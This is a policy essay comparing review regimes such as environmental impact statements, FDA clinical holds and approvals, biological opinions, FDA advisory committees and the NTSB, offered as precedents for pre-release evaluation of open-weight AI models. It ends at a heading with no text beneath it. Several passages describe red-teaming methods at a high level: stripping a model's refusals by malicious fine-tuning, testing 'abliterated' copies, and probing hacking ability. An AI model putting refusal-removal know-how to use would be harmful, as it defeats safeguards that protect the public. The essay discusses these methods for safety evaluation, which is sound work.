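# Advisory, suspensive and prohibitive review: precedents for evaluating open-weight AI models before release

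## What can an adverse finding do, and why does it matter for open-weight models?

Governments review many risky activities before they begin. In the United States, federal agencies study the environmental effects of a pipeline or a ski resort before permitting it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines plans to test a new drug on people, and later decides whether a company may sell it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Any of these reviews can produce an adverse finding, which is a reviewer's conclusion that an activity is too dangerous or that nobody has shown it to be safe enough. The legal force of such findings varies widely between regimes. Governments and AI companies now have to decide what force they should have for AI models, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify.

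### One finding under three rules

Suppose a company plans to publish an open-weight model on a Friday. On Thursday, an outside evaluator reports that the model found a flaw in software that many hospitals use, wrote working code to exploit it, and coached a tester with no security training through the break-in. The company does not dispute the result. Whether it may still publish on Friday depends on the kind of rule that governs the release.

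Under an advisory rule, someone must make or consider the finding, but the activity may lawfully go ahead regardless. A company might have to commission an evaluation, respond to it, or publish it with the model, but it could still release the model after an adverse finding. Environmental impact statements work this way. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write one before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. One such statement concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State, where the state's game department warned that the valley might lose more than half of its mule deer. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if the entire herd would be lost. The Court has kept to that reading, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh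 called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in a 2025 opinion quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*.

A suspensive finding requires an activity to stop or wait until the applicant cures stated defects or a set period ends. Under such a rule, the company may spend Friday retraining the model or drafting a rebuttal, but it may not release the model. FDA has a similar power over drug trials, called a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. (An IND, or investigational new drug application, is the filing a company makes before it gives an unapproved drug to people.) A proposed trial on hold may not start, and no participant may receive the drug, until FDA tells the applicant that it has lifted the hold.

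A prohibitive rule also keeps the model unpublished on Friday, but publication was already unlawful on Thursday morning, before anyone had read the evaluator's report, because no regulator had approved the model. Prohibitive effect means that the activity stays unlawful unless and until the reviewer approves it, so a bad finding leaves the existing ban in place. For example, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as it now stands, forbids anyone to ship a new drug across state lines unless an approval is in effect for it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes this arrangement as a combination of two powers, in which the regulator can require tests and can veto the product based on the results. The veto also strengthens the power to require tests, since a company that needs the regulator's consent has good reason to run them the way the regulator wants.

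On that Friday morning, a suspensive rule and a prohibitive rule look the same to the company. But if the evaluator never sends a report, a company under a suspensive rule can usually publish unless it has been ordered to wait, while one under a prohibitive rule still needs permission.

| Regime | What the reviewer examines | Effect of an adverse finding | What may lawfully happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
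| Environmental impact statement | A project that a federal agency builds, funds or approves | Advisory | The agency may still approve the project |
| Clinical hold | A trial of a drug on people | Suspensive | The applicant corrects the stated defects and waits for FDA to lift the hold |
| Drug approval | A drug that a company wants to sell | Prohibitive | The drug stays off the market; the company may gather more evidence and try again |
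| Nuclear licensing | A reactor at a particular site | Prohibitive | The reactor stays unbuilt or idle; the company may revise its application |

"Pre-market review" describes this group only loosely. It fits a drug, which a company makes in quantity and sells, but an impact statement and a reactor licence concern projects tied to a place, and a clinical hold concerns an experiment. The impact statement also differs from the others because it covers only projects with federal involvement, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) notes, and because the agency that writes it often also decides whether to grant the permit.

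### What the company would publish, and what the evaluator measured

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts billions of them until the model's outputs are close to what its developers want. A comparatively short program then combines the weights with a user's text to compute a reply. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

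*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as open-weight if the public can download its parameters. It distinguishes these models from fully open-source ones because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance group, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

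The alternative is hosted access, where the file stays on servers that the developer controls and customers send and receive text through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can watch for abuse, filter requests, close an account, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Publishing the weights gives up those controls, and nobody can recall the published copies. But it also lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere, and lets researchers study the model's internal workings, which an API hides. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override its safeguards too.

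A developer can use staged release to move from one arrangement to the other, widening access in steps. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only once the safety evaluations were complete.

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of a model's capabilities and safeguards before its weights are released. A capability test measures how far the model gets with a task, such as breaking into a practice network. A safeguard test checks whether the model refuses harmful requests and how much work it takes to get round the refusal. Evaluators can sensibly test a hosted model as customers will use it, as a whole system with the filters running. For an open-weight model, that would measure the wrong thing, because anyone who downloads the model can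 undo its refusals by training it on a few harmful examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to attack the weights directly, by malicious fine-tuning or by editing the model, and to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. Ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour. Tse and colleagues also want the model compared with existing tools, since it adds little risk if it only provides what attackers can easily find elsewhere.

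*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a review that the developers adopted voluntarily and whose findings are advisory. For the tests that assume a malicious user, the developers examine each release candidate alongside an "abliterated" copy, from which they have removed the tendency to refuse. If the altered copy cannot do the harmful task either, the safety of the release does not depend on the model's refusals. Outside testers also get early access. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tests hacking ability, and a federal laboratory in Spiez tests whether the model can help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The results, with a recommendation from the project's safety and security lead, then "inform a release/no-release decision".

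Most AI evaluation has no more force than this, and often has less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose models in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few were binding, and the most common arrangement was for developers to assess themselves. The testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

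Several writers want more than that, but they disagree on what. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers suspend a release, pending re-evaluation, when a model crosses a defined "red line". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages regulators who would eventually authorise high-risk models or require further tests and safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that mandatory reviews have no force unless the law bans the models that fail them, including open ones. The disagreement has some urgency because the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A hacking ability that appears in a hosted model this year may well appear next year in a model that somebody proposes to publish.

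### Five questions that the labels leave open

The terms advisory, suspensive and prohibitive describe little more than what happens after an adverse finding. A single agency may not fit just one of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), FDA's comments to a company about its trial are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them. The same concern about the same dose can therefore be a suggestion or a command, depending on whether FDA issues a hold order.

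A long suspension can also be hard to tell from a ban if the company cannot fix the defect that caused it. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year or longer, FDA may move the application to inactive status. Statutes also overlap, so a project whose impact statement has only advisory effect under NEPA may still be forbidden by another law. In the Methow Valley case, the Supreme Court observed that other laws can impose duties that NEPA does not, and gave the Endangered Species Act as an example.

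The default rule determines what the law allows if the deadline passes without a response from the reviewer. Suppose the evaluator in the imagined case has twenty models to test and staff for five. Fifteen models would be released unexamined if the default is permission, while a default of refusal would make all fifteen developers wait, including those with harmless models. The FDA operates under both defaults. An application to begin a drug trial either goes ahead or goes on hold, according to the agency's guidance on answering holds, whereas the statutory ban on selling a drug stays in place until an approval takes effect.

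The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle whether the activity is safe. In the imagined case the evidence was clear, because the tester got in. Suppose instead that the model had failed at the break-in forty times in a row. It might lack the ability, or the testers might have lacked the skill to draw it out. Even if the forty attempts were independent and well designed, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, and an attacker with a private copy can try thousands of times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 paper on adversarial testing, therefore urges evaluators to report the claim that their results support rather than the raw observation, and to set the criteria for a decision before anyone has to make it. Forty failures clear the model if the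 reviewer must prove danger, but they may not be enough if the company must prove safety. On this point, the rules for drug trials lean towards making the company prove safety, since FDA may impose a hold merely because an application contains too little information to assess the risk to participants.

The burden of action falls on the side that must start the next proceeding, such as a lawsuit or an appeal, to get its way. A company that bears this burden can be stuck even if it has the better evidence. In the Methow Valley, the burden fell on the resort's opponents. Four organisations appealed within the Forest Service, lost, and then sued. Under a clinical hold, it falls on the applicant, who must answer the agency's objections or ask it to reconsider. For a release due on Friday, the burden can matter more than the merits, because an agency that needs a court order to stop publication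 loses if it cannot find a judge in time.

A block also needs a way to end. FDA lifts a clinical hold once the applicant has answered every listed deficiency in writing and the agency, which allows itself 30 days to review the reply, is satisfied. In other regimes, a block may expire on a set date or be overturned by a court. Ending a block the way FDA does requires a defect that someone can describe and correct. "The model helps with cyberattacks" is too vague, because the company couldn't tell whether a retrained version would pass without knowing which tasks the model must fail, and after how much tampering.

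Post-market power is the legal power to restrict, correct or recall a product already in use. Carpenter and Ezell list what the FDA can do after approving a drug: demand new warnings, order further studies, collect reports of injuries and take the drug off the market. A regulator with these powers can tolerate some mistaken approvals. Once a model's weights are published, however, a regulator can mainly act against intermediaries. MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach platforms such as Hugging Face, from which people download models, and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them, but concedes that it could not easily reach facilities and users abroad.

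## What happens when an environmental impact statement finds serious harm?

Under NEPA, which took effect in 1970, a federal agency may approve a project even if it expects the project to do serious harm. Impact statements still have a reputation for stopping projects, which is partly deserved because opponents can sue over the quality of a statement, and a judge who finds it inadequate can cancel the approval.

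### From proposal to decision

NEPA covers a private ski resort in a national forest, because the developer needs a federal permit, but not one on private land that needs no federal permit or money. It can also apply to regulations and to plans for managing public land.

About 99 percent of reviews end without a full impact statement, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. Agencies keep lists of routine activities, called categorical exclusions, that normally do no significant damage and need little further study. If a project isn't on the list and its effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the damage would be significant. If it would not be, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the review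 ends. Otherwise the agency must prepare a full statement. Environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average.

Developers have some influence over which route their project takes through review. Suppose a planned road would drain a wetland. If the developer agrees to move the road or restore a wetland elsewhere, the expected damage may fall below the threshold. The agency can then issue a finding of no significant impact, on condition that the developer does what it agreed to do.

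The Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Timelines* sets out the public stages of a full statement. The agency publishes a notice of intent, then a draft, then a final statement, and then a record of decision announcing what it has chosen to do. The statement must describe the project's expected effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives, and any resources it would permanently use up.

A proposed railway in Utah went through all of these stages, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). In 2020 a group of seven counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new railway lines, for permission to build 88 miles of track. The line would carry crude oil out of the remote Uinta Basin, where producers were trucking it over mountain passes. The Board's draft statement, published that October,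 named one route as the environmentally preferred option and recommended preliminary measures to reduce the damage, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB issues environmental document for proposed Utah rail line* (2020). After six public meetings and more than 1,900 comments, the Board published its final statement in August 2021, predicting significant harm to wetlands, land use and recreation. It approved the railway that December, concluding that the benefits to transport and the local economy outweighed the harm.

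Parts of this sequence came from the Council's regulations rather than the Act itself. The regulations required agencies to seek comments on the draft from other agencies and the public, respond to serious opposing views, and wait at least 30 days after the final statement before deciding. The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025. Agencies must still obey the Act, but they now have more freedom to set their own procedures.

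### Why a harmful project can still win approval

In its 1984 statement on the Methow Valley ski resort, the Forest Service was fairly frank about the damage. Of the 75 native species it considered, it expected 31 to decline within a decade and 24 to increase. It expected pine martens and nesting goshawks to disappear from the site. It thought the valley's deer herd might shrink by 15 percent, and reported the state game department's much higher estimate of the loss. The Forest Service expected no harm to endangered species; such harm would have triggered a stricter law and a separate document called a biological opinion. It then recommended a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time, the second largest of five options that included building nothing.

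A federal appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to work out how to reduce the damage before issuing a permit, and had to analyse the worst case if it could not make a reasoned estimate of the effect on the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements in 1989. It held that an agency must discuss possible remedies in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but need not adopt a plan to reduce it. The Forest Service could not have carried out much of such a plan, because the main threat to the deer came from houses and shops that others would build on private land under county and state control.

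The Council had once required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing, but in 1986 it replaced that requirement with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence. The Court accepted the change and found that the Act did not require a worst-case analysis. It wrote that NEPA prohibits only "uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action." An agency that cannot tell how many deer will die therefore does not bear the burden of proving that the herd is safe before it approves the resort, provided it addresses the uncertainty openly.

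The resort was never built. Its backers abandoned it for financial and logistical reasons in 1995, six years after the ruling in their favour, according to the local history essay *The U.S. Supreme Court rules that the Environmental Impact Statement* (Kershner, 2011).

### How a duty to write a report came to delay projects

Scholars have debated whether Congress expected anyone to enforce NEPA in court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, established in practice that courts would enforce it in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The Commission, which then licensed nuclear reactors, had adopted rules under which its staff would write environmental statements but its hearing boards would ignore them unless somebody raised an environmental objection. NEPA requires the statement to "accompany" a proposal through the agency's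 review. The Commission read this as requiring only that the statement be kept in the same file as the proposal.

The court said that this reading made "a mockery of the Act". It also doubted that every bad project would attract an opponent with the information, energy and money to fight it, so the boards had to consider the environment on their own initiative. The ruling's more lasting contribution was to separate agencies' substantive duties from their procedural ones. Agencies had wide discretion in weighing environmental harm against other goals, and judges could rarely overturn the result. But the procedural duties were strict, and courts had to reverse any decision made without properly considering the environment.

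This gave opponents an indirect way to fight a project. They could seldom win by arguing that it would do too much harm, but they could argue that the agency had omitted an issue from the statement or studied it too little. A judge who agreed could vacate (cancel) the approval. The agency would then have to correct the statement and make a new decision, which could be the same as the first, and the developer had no permit in the meantime.

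A court order of this kind in effect turns an advisory review into a suspensive one. Courts issue it because of a defect in the report, not because of the harm the report describes. An agency that plainly predicts the loss of an entire deer herd can therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that overlooks a modest effect on trout. Opponents must go to court to obtain the order, but once they have it, the agency and the developer have to do the work of getting the approval back.

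Agencies responded by writing longer statements. Courts defer to agencies much less on subjects a statement omits than on those it covers, according to a 2023 study by Bennon and Wilson quoted in Forest Policy Pub's *High litigation rates for energy projects* (2023). Opponents therefore have reason to use the comment period to suggest effects and alternatives that nobody has studied, and agencies have reason to study everything. The Supreme Court majority put the Utah statement at more than 3,600 pages, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor described it as a 600-page report with appendices and responses to comments.

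Despite the statement's length, environmental groups and a Colorado county sued, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit vacated both the statement and the Board's approval of the railway. The Board had acknowledged that the railway could lead to more oil drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, and estimated that the additional oil could produce between 0.04 and 0.1 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. But it had not analysed these effects fully, because it had no authority over oil wells or refineries. The appeals court thought it should have done so anyway. Construction had still not begun when the case reached the Supreme Court.

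All eight justices who took part in the 2025 decision sided with the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that NEPA did not require the Board to study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. He added that courts should defer to an agency's choices about the length, detail and scope of a statement if they "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the other three and reached the same result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of what other companies might do with its cargo, so it was not responsible for those harms and did not have to study them. When the Board approved the line, one of its members had disagreed, arguing that the Board could refuse it because of the drilling.

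Kavanaugh also wrote that even when a statement falls short, a court need not vacate the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project if it had put more in the statement. The Court did not need this point to decide the case, because it had found the Utah statement adequate. But the point may matter more than the ruling on oil wells. If lower courts adopt it, opponents who want a project stopped will have to find a gap in the statement and also persuade a judge that filling it could have changed the agency's decision. That will be hard if the agency has already accepted worse harms.

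The Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus called the decision "a major cutback" in an interview with Michigan Public (2025). He read it as a categorical bar on considering effects upstream and downstream of a project, and said, "Right or wrong, that's not been the NEPA law for 50 years." The decision left some legal issues about the railway unresolved, because the D.C. Circuit had also faulted the Board under other statutes and the Supreme Court agreed to review only the NEPA question about oil wells and refineries.

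### How long it takes, and how often it ends in court

The best figures on how long reviews take come from the Council on Environmental Quality, which examined 1,903 final statements that federal agencies published between 2010 and 2024. The median time from the notice of intent to the final statement was 3.2 years for statements finished between 2010 and 2018 and 2.8 years for those finished between 2019 and 2024. By 2024 it had fallen to 2.2 years. Fifteen of the statements took between 13 and 14 years.

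These figures cannot show how much of the time was spent on environmental study. Agencies do not consistently record when they pause a review, so a two-year wait for a developer to find money looks the same as two extra years of writing. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental review, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

Congress tried to shorten the process in 2023. Agencies must now normally finish a statement within two years and an assessment within one, though they can extend these deadlines. The text of a statement may not normally exceed 150 pages, about the length of the Methow Valley statement of 1984. The limit excludes appendices, so an agency worried about lawsuits can put its extra studies there. In 2024 agencies finished 41 percent of statements in two years or less, up from 24 percent in 2019, but many of those reviews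 began before the new law, so it is too early to credit the deadline. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, a bill that would give opponents less time to sue and further limit when courts may set approvals aside.

Estimates of how often NEPA reviews lead to lawsuits depend heavily on what researchers count. Opponents file just over 100 NEPA cases a year on average, according to a passage quoted by Forest Policy Pub. Earlier studies divided that number by all the federal actions open to challenge, including categorical exclusions, which makes lawsuits look very rare. For large energy projects, however, Resources' *Delays to wind and solar energy projects* found that a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed full impact statements were challenged in court. Both ways of counting are sound, but the second is more useful to someone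 deciding whether to finance a wind farm.

Agencies win most of the cases that reach the appeals courts. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, worked with lawyers at Holland & Knight to collect 387 appellate cases from 2013 to 2022. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, the institute's report, found that agencies won about 80 percent of them and did about as well defending short assessments as full statements. Results were similar in 2025, when the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 appellate cases and found that agencies won 71 percent of the substantive ones, or 81 percent including partial victories.

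Litigation can delay a project for years even when the agency wins. In the Breakthrough Institute's sample, appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the review was published. The institute calculated that litigation delayed energy projects by an average of 3.9 years, even though agencies won 71 percent of those cases. Ten groups brought two-thirds of the challenges to forest management projects, such as thinning and logging, and won only 23 percent of them.

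Not all of the 4.2 years is delay. The period starts when the agency publishes its review, before anyone has sued, and work can continue during the lawsuit unless a judge intervenes or the project's backers decide that building is too risky. The sample also leaves out cases that settle or end in the district court, which may well be shorter. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on an environmental law blog, objected that most NEPA cases start in the district courts and that appeals are only the second stage of litigation.

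The institute answered part of this criticism with *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases from both levels of court. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) called the new study better and more open about its limits, but said its conclusions and policy recommendations did not account for those limits.

### Do the statements change decisions?

There is reason to think that environmental impact statements affect agencies' decisions. Before NEPA, according to the D.C. Circuit, the Atomic Energy Commission had continually maintained that it had no legal authority to consider the environmental effects of its decisions. NEPA gave it both the authority and the duty to do so. An agency with that authority can refuse a project or attach conditions to it on environmental grounds, although NEPA requires neither. The Supreme Court also thought the required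 procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", in the same opinion that allowed the Forest Service to permit a ski resort despite the harm to a mule deer herd.

The Methow Valley case offers some support for this. When the regional forester approved the resort, he ordered the local forest supervisor to identify and carry out measures to limit the damage, and he made the permit conditional on an agreement with the state and the county about those measures. The statement also gave local governments warning while they still had time to restrict building on the deer's winter range. These effects are modest and fall well short of protecting the herd, but an advisory review can produce changes of this kind.

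Developers may also change a project before an agency writes a statement. A developer who moves a road to avoid a wetland, and so qualifies for a finding of no significant impact, has changed the project because of NEPA. The move protects the wetland and saves the developer perhaps two years of review, and it is hard to say which mattered more to the developer.

Critics think the process mostly produces paper. In *Seven County*, Kavanaugh wrote that intrusive judges had made agencies afraid of litigation, so the agencies wrote ever longer statements. He also argued that some opponents use NEPA against projects that satisfy every other environmental law, including wind and solar farms, and that developers never propose some projects because they expect a fight. In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier blame NEPA delays and litigation for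 an Alaskan gold mine starting production 17 years late. All three are lawyers who have represented mining interests, and the mine is an extreme case, but developers cannot know in advance which projects will face such long delays.

The Breakthrough Institute reasonably takes the agencies' high success rate as evidence that most of the litigation is wasted, since courts seldom make agencies change their reviews. But agencies would also win most of their cases if the threat of a lawsuit had made them careful, or had led them to drop approvals they could not defend. The win rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers only the decisions that agencies went ahead with and opponents challenged in court.

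The Council's figures also leave out statements that agencies cancelled, and they do not record how a project changed between the first proposal and the final decision. They therefore exclude a developer who abandons a bad site after reading the draft statement, as well as one who gives up a good site because the review has used up the money.

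## When do findings without legal force change what people do?

An environmental impact statement gets much of its practical force from the lawsuits that opponents can bring over its quality. Other official reviewers in the United States also issue findings that are not strictly binding, but recipients usually follow them. Some comply because they could otherwise face prosecution, others because ignoring the advice would look bad. In a dispute over two papers on bird flu, scientific journals delayed publication for several months, then published after the official reviewers changed their minds.

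### Biological opinions

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions will not jeopardise the survival of a protected species. An agency planning a dam or a timber sale that may harm such a species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, NOAA Fisheries. The consulted agency replies with a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardise the species. If it would, the opinion must outline any "reasonable and prudent alternatives" that would avoid the harm, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1997.

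Formally, this is advice from one agency to another, and the agency with the project makes the final decision. The Court considered how free an agency is to ignore such advice in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Service had advised the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs an irrigation scheme on the Oregon-California border, to keep two reservoirs above certain levels to protect two species of fish. Ranchers and irrigation districts who wanted the water sued. The government argued that the Service had not caused their loss, because the Bureau controlled the water and could ignore the opinion. The justices unanimously disagreed, describing the effect of such opinions as "virtually determinative", since an agency could disregard one only at its own peril and that of its employees.

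The peril comes from another part of the Act, which makes it an offence for anyone to "take" a protected animal. Taking includes killing and, in the Eleventh Circuit's account of the rules, can include significantly impairing breeding, feeding or sheltering. At the time of *Bennett*, a knowing violation could bring a $50,000 fine and a year in prison. A large water project may well kill some fish even if its managers are careful, so they need some protection from liability.

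If the Service finds no jeopardy, or can offer an acceptable alternative, it issues an incidental take statement, which describes the accidental harm it expects and sets terms for limiting that harm. An agency that follows those terms is exempt from penalties for the animals it harms, as *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen*, an appeals court decision, explains. An agency that rejects the Service's opinion loses the exemption and may have to defend its own view of the biology against that of the government's specialists.

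The Service rarely has to block a project. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, then at the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, examined 88,290 consultations from 2008 to 2015 and found none in which a jeopardy finding had stopped a project or forced extensive changes. Agencies may have learned to design projects that pass, or the Service may be reluctant to object. *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen 2012), a study of more than 4,000 biological opinions, describes the practical effect of the Act's companion rule, which covers damage to habitat, as contested.

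A special committee can also exempt a project from the Act altogether. It is nicknamed the God Squad (National Geographic, 2026, *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife*). *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reports that in 2026 a federal judge dismissed a challenge to a NOAA Fisheries analysis of oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico because the committee had since exempted the drilling. Once the committee had lifted the underlying ban, the quality of the analysis no longer mattered legally.

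### FDA advisory committees

Before deciding on a drug, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts, usually with some patient or consumer representatives, to debate the evidence in public and vote. It doesn't have to call a meeting or follow the vote.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, of which 271 concerned the first approval of a product (Brennan, 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*). It found that the FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 percent of the time, and that in three-quarters of those disagreements the FDA was stricter than its advisers. The FDA was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided. Media coverage, statements by public speakers and committee members' conflicts of interest made no detectable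 difference.

A later study seems to point the other way. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88 percent of the votes they could compare, but when the agency disagreed, it was usually by approving a drug the committee had voted against.

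Much of the difference comes from how long each study followed the drugs. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first year after each vote. Daval and colleagues found that 88 percent of the new drugs that committees had voted down were still unapproved by the FDA one year after the vote. By November 2022, 67 percent were still unapproved, though new evidence may have emerged in the meantime. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable vote is therefore often followed by a long delay, though the weaker drugs would probably have taken longer anyway.

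Frequent agreement also does not show that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was going to do, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the answer it wants.

The best-known disagreement concerns aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA instead based its June 2021 approval on the drug's effect on protein deposits in the brain. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then limited coverage mostly to patients in trials, and the manufacturer discontinued the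 drug in 2024. The committee could not stop the approval, but its public vote gave doctors and insurers a reason to distrust the approval. Daval said in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* that the FDA granted approval over a committee's objection about once a year between 2010 and 2021.

An agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The number of FDA drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agency held 38 meetings across all products in 2024 and 14 in 2025. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). The health department replied that it would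 still convene committees case by case (BioSpace, *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*). The investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA departed from three of seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16 percent of votes in the previous five years, though seven votes are too few to establish a trend (BioSpace, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*).

The committees returned to prominence in 2026, when one reviewed a melanoma treatment from the company Replimune that the FDA had twice rejected. In July the committee voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The FDA approved the treatment in August, although its own scientists had argued against the evidence (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*). This is fairly good evidence that a committee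 can change the agency's mind, though the FDA had also been changing its leaders, and patients and doctors had lobbied hard.

Another case from that month is harder to interpret, because the FDA might well have refused approval without a committee vote. *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) reports that a committee voted 9 to 3 that Capricor, a biotechnology company, had not shown that its cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy worked. The FDA rejected the therapy in November. But it had already rejected it in 2025, after cancelling an earlier committee meeting, and its scientists were sceptical before the vote. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency also accused the company of serious violations of data integrity.

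The value of the advice also depends on who chooses the advisers. In July an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs that the health secretary favours, despite thin evidence that they are safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The panel included people who promote peptides, as Perrone had reported beforehand (2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. In September the FDA began a national search for more members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its process.

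### Accident investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent future ones. It cannot order an airline, a railway or another agency to do anything. Many of its recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and is part of the Department of Transportation.

Congress lets the Department of Transportation reject NTSB recommendations but requires it to answer them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days and state whether the Department intends to adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the Department intends to adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free public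 database. Each year the Secretary must also report to Congress on unfinished and refused recommendations about airline operations, and explain any missed deadlines. The Department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) adds a 30-day limit for replies to urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on open ones.

The NTSB then grades the replies. Its labels include "Open Acceptable Response" and "Open Unacceptable Response", according to *Aviation Recommendations* from PHMSA, the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous cargo. An official who refuses a recommendation therefore leaves a written explanation that reporters and lawyers can find after a later crash.

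The NTSB has long said that about 80 percent of its recommendations are accepted. That is impressive for a body with no regulatory power, but the NTSB itself decides what counts as acceptance and can accept an alternative to what it asked for. The figure also doesn't show how many changes the recipients would have made anyway. According to an FAA fact sheet that Flying described some years ago, the FAA was acting on advice about fatigue among pilots and mechanics. However, it was not considering a recommended requirement for crash-resistant recorders on certain turbine-powered aircraft, and was asking operators about voluntary data monitoring.

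Acceptance can also take decades. After a 1969 train crash in Darien, Connecticut, the NTSB called for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress required the technology on major lines in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The NTSB still takes its advice to Congress when regulators are slow. In 2026 it published a comparison of two bills against its own recommendation that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of nearby aircraft. By its reading, one bill would require the equipment everywhere the NTSB had asked for it, and the other in none of those places.

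### Two papers on bird flu

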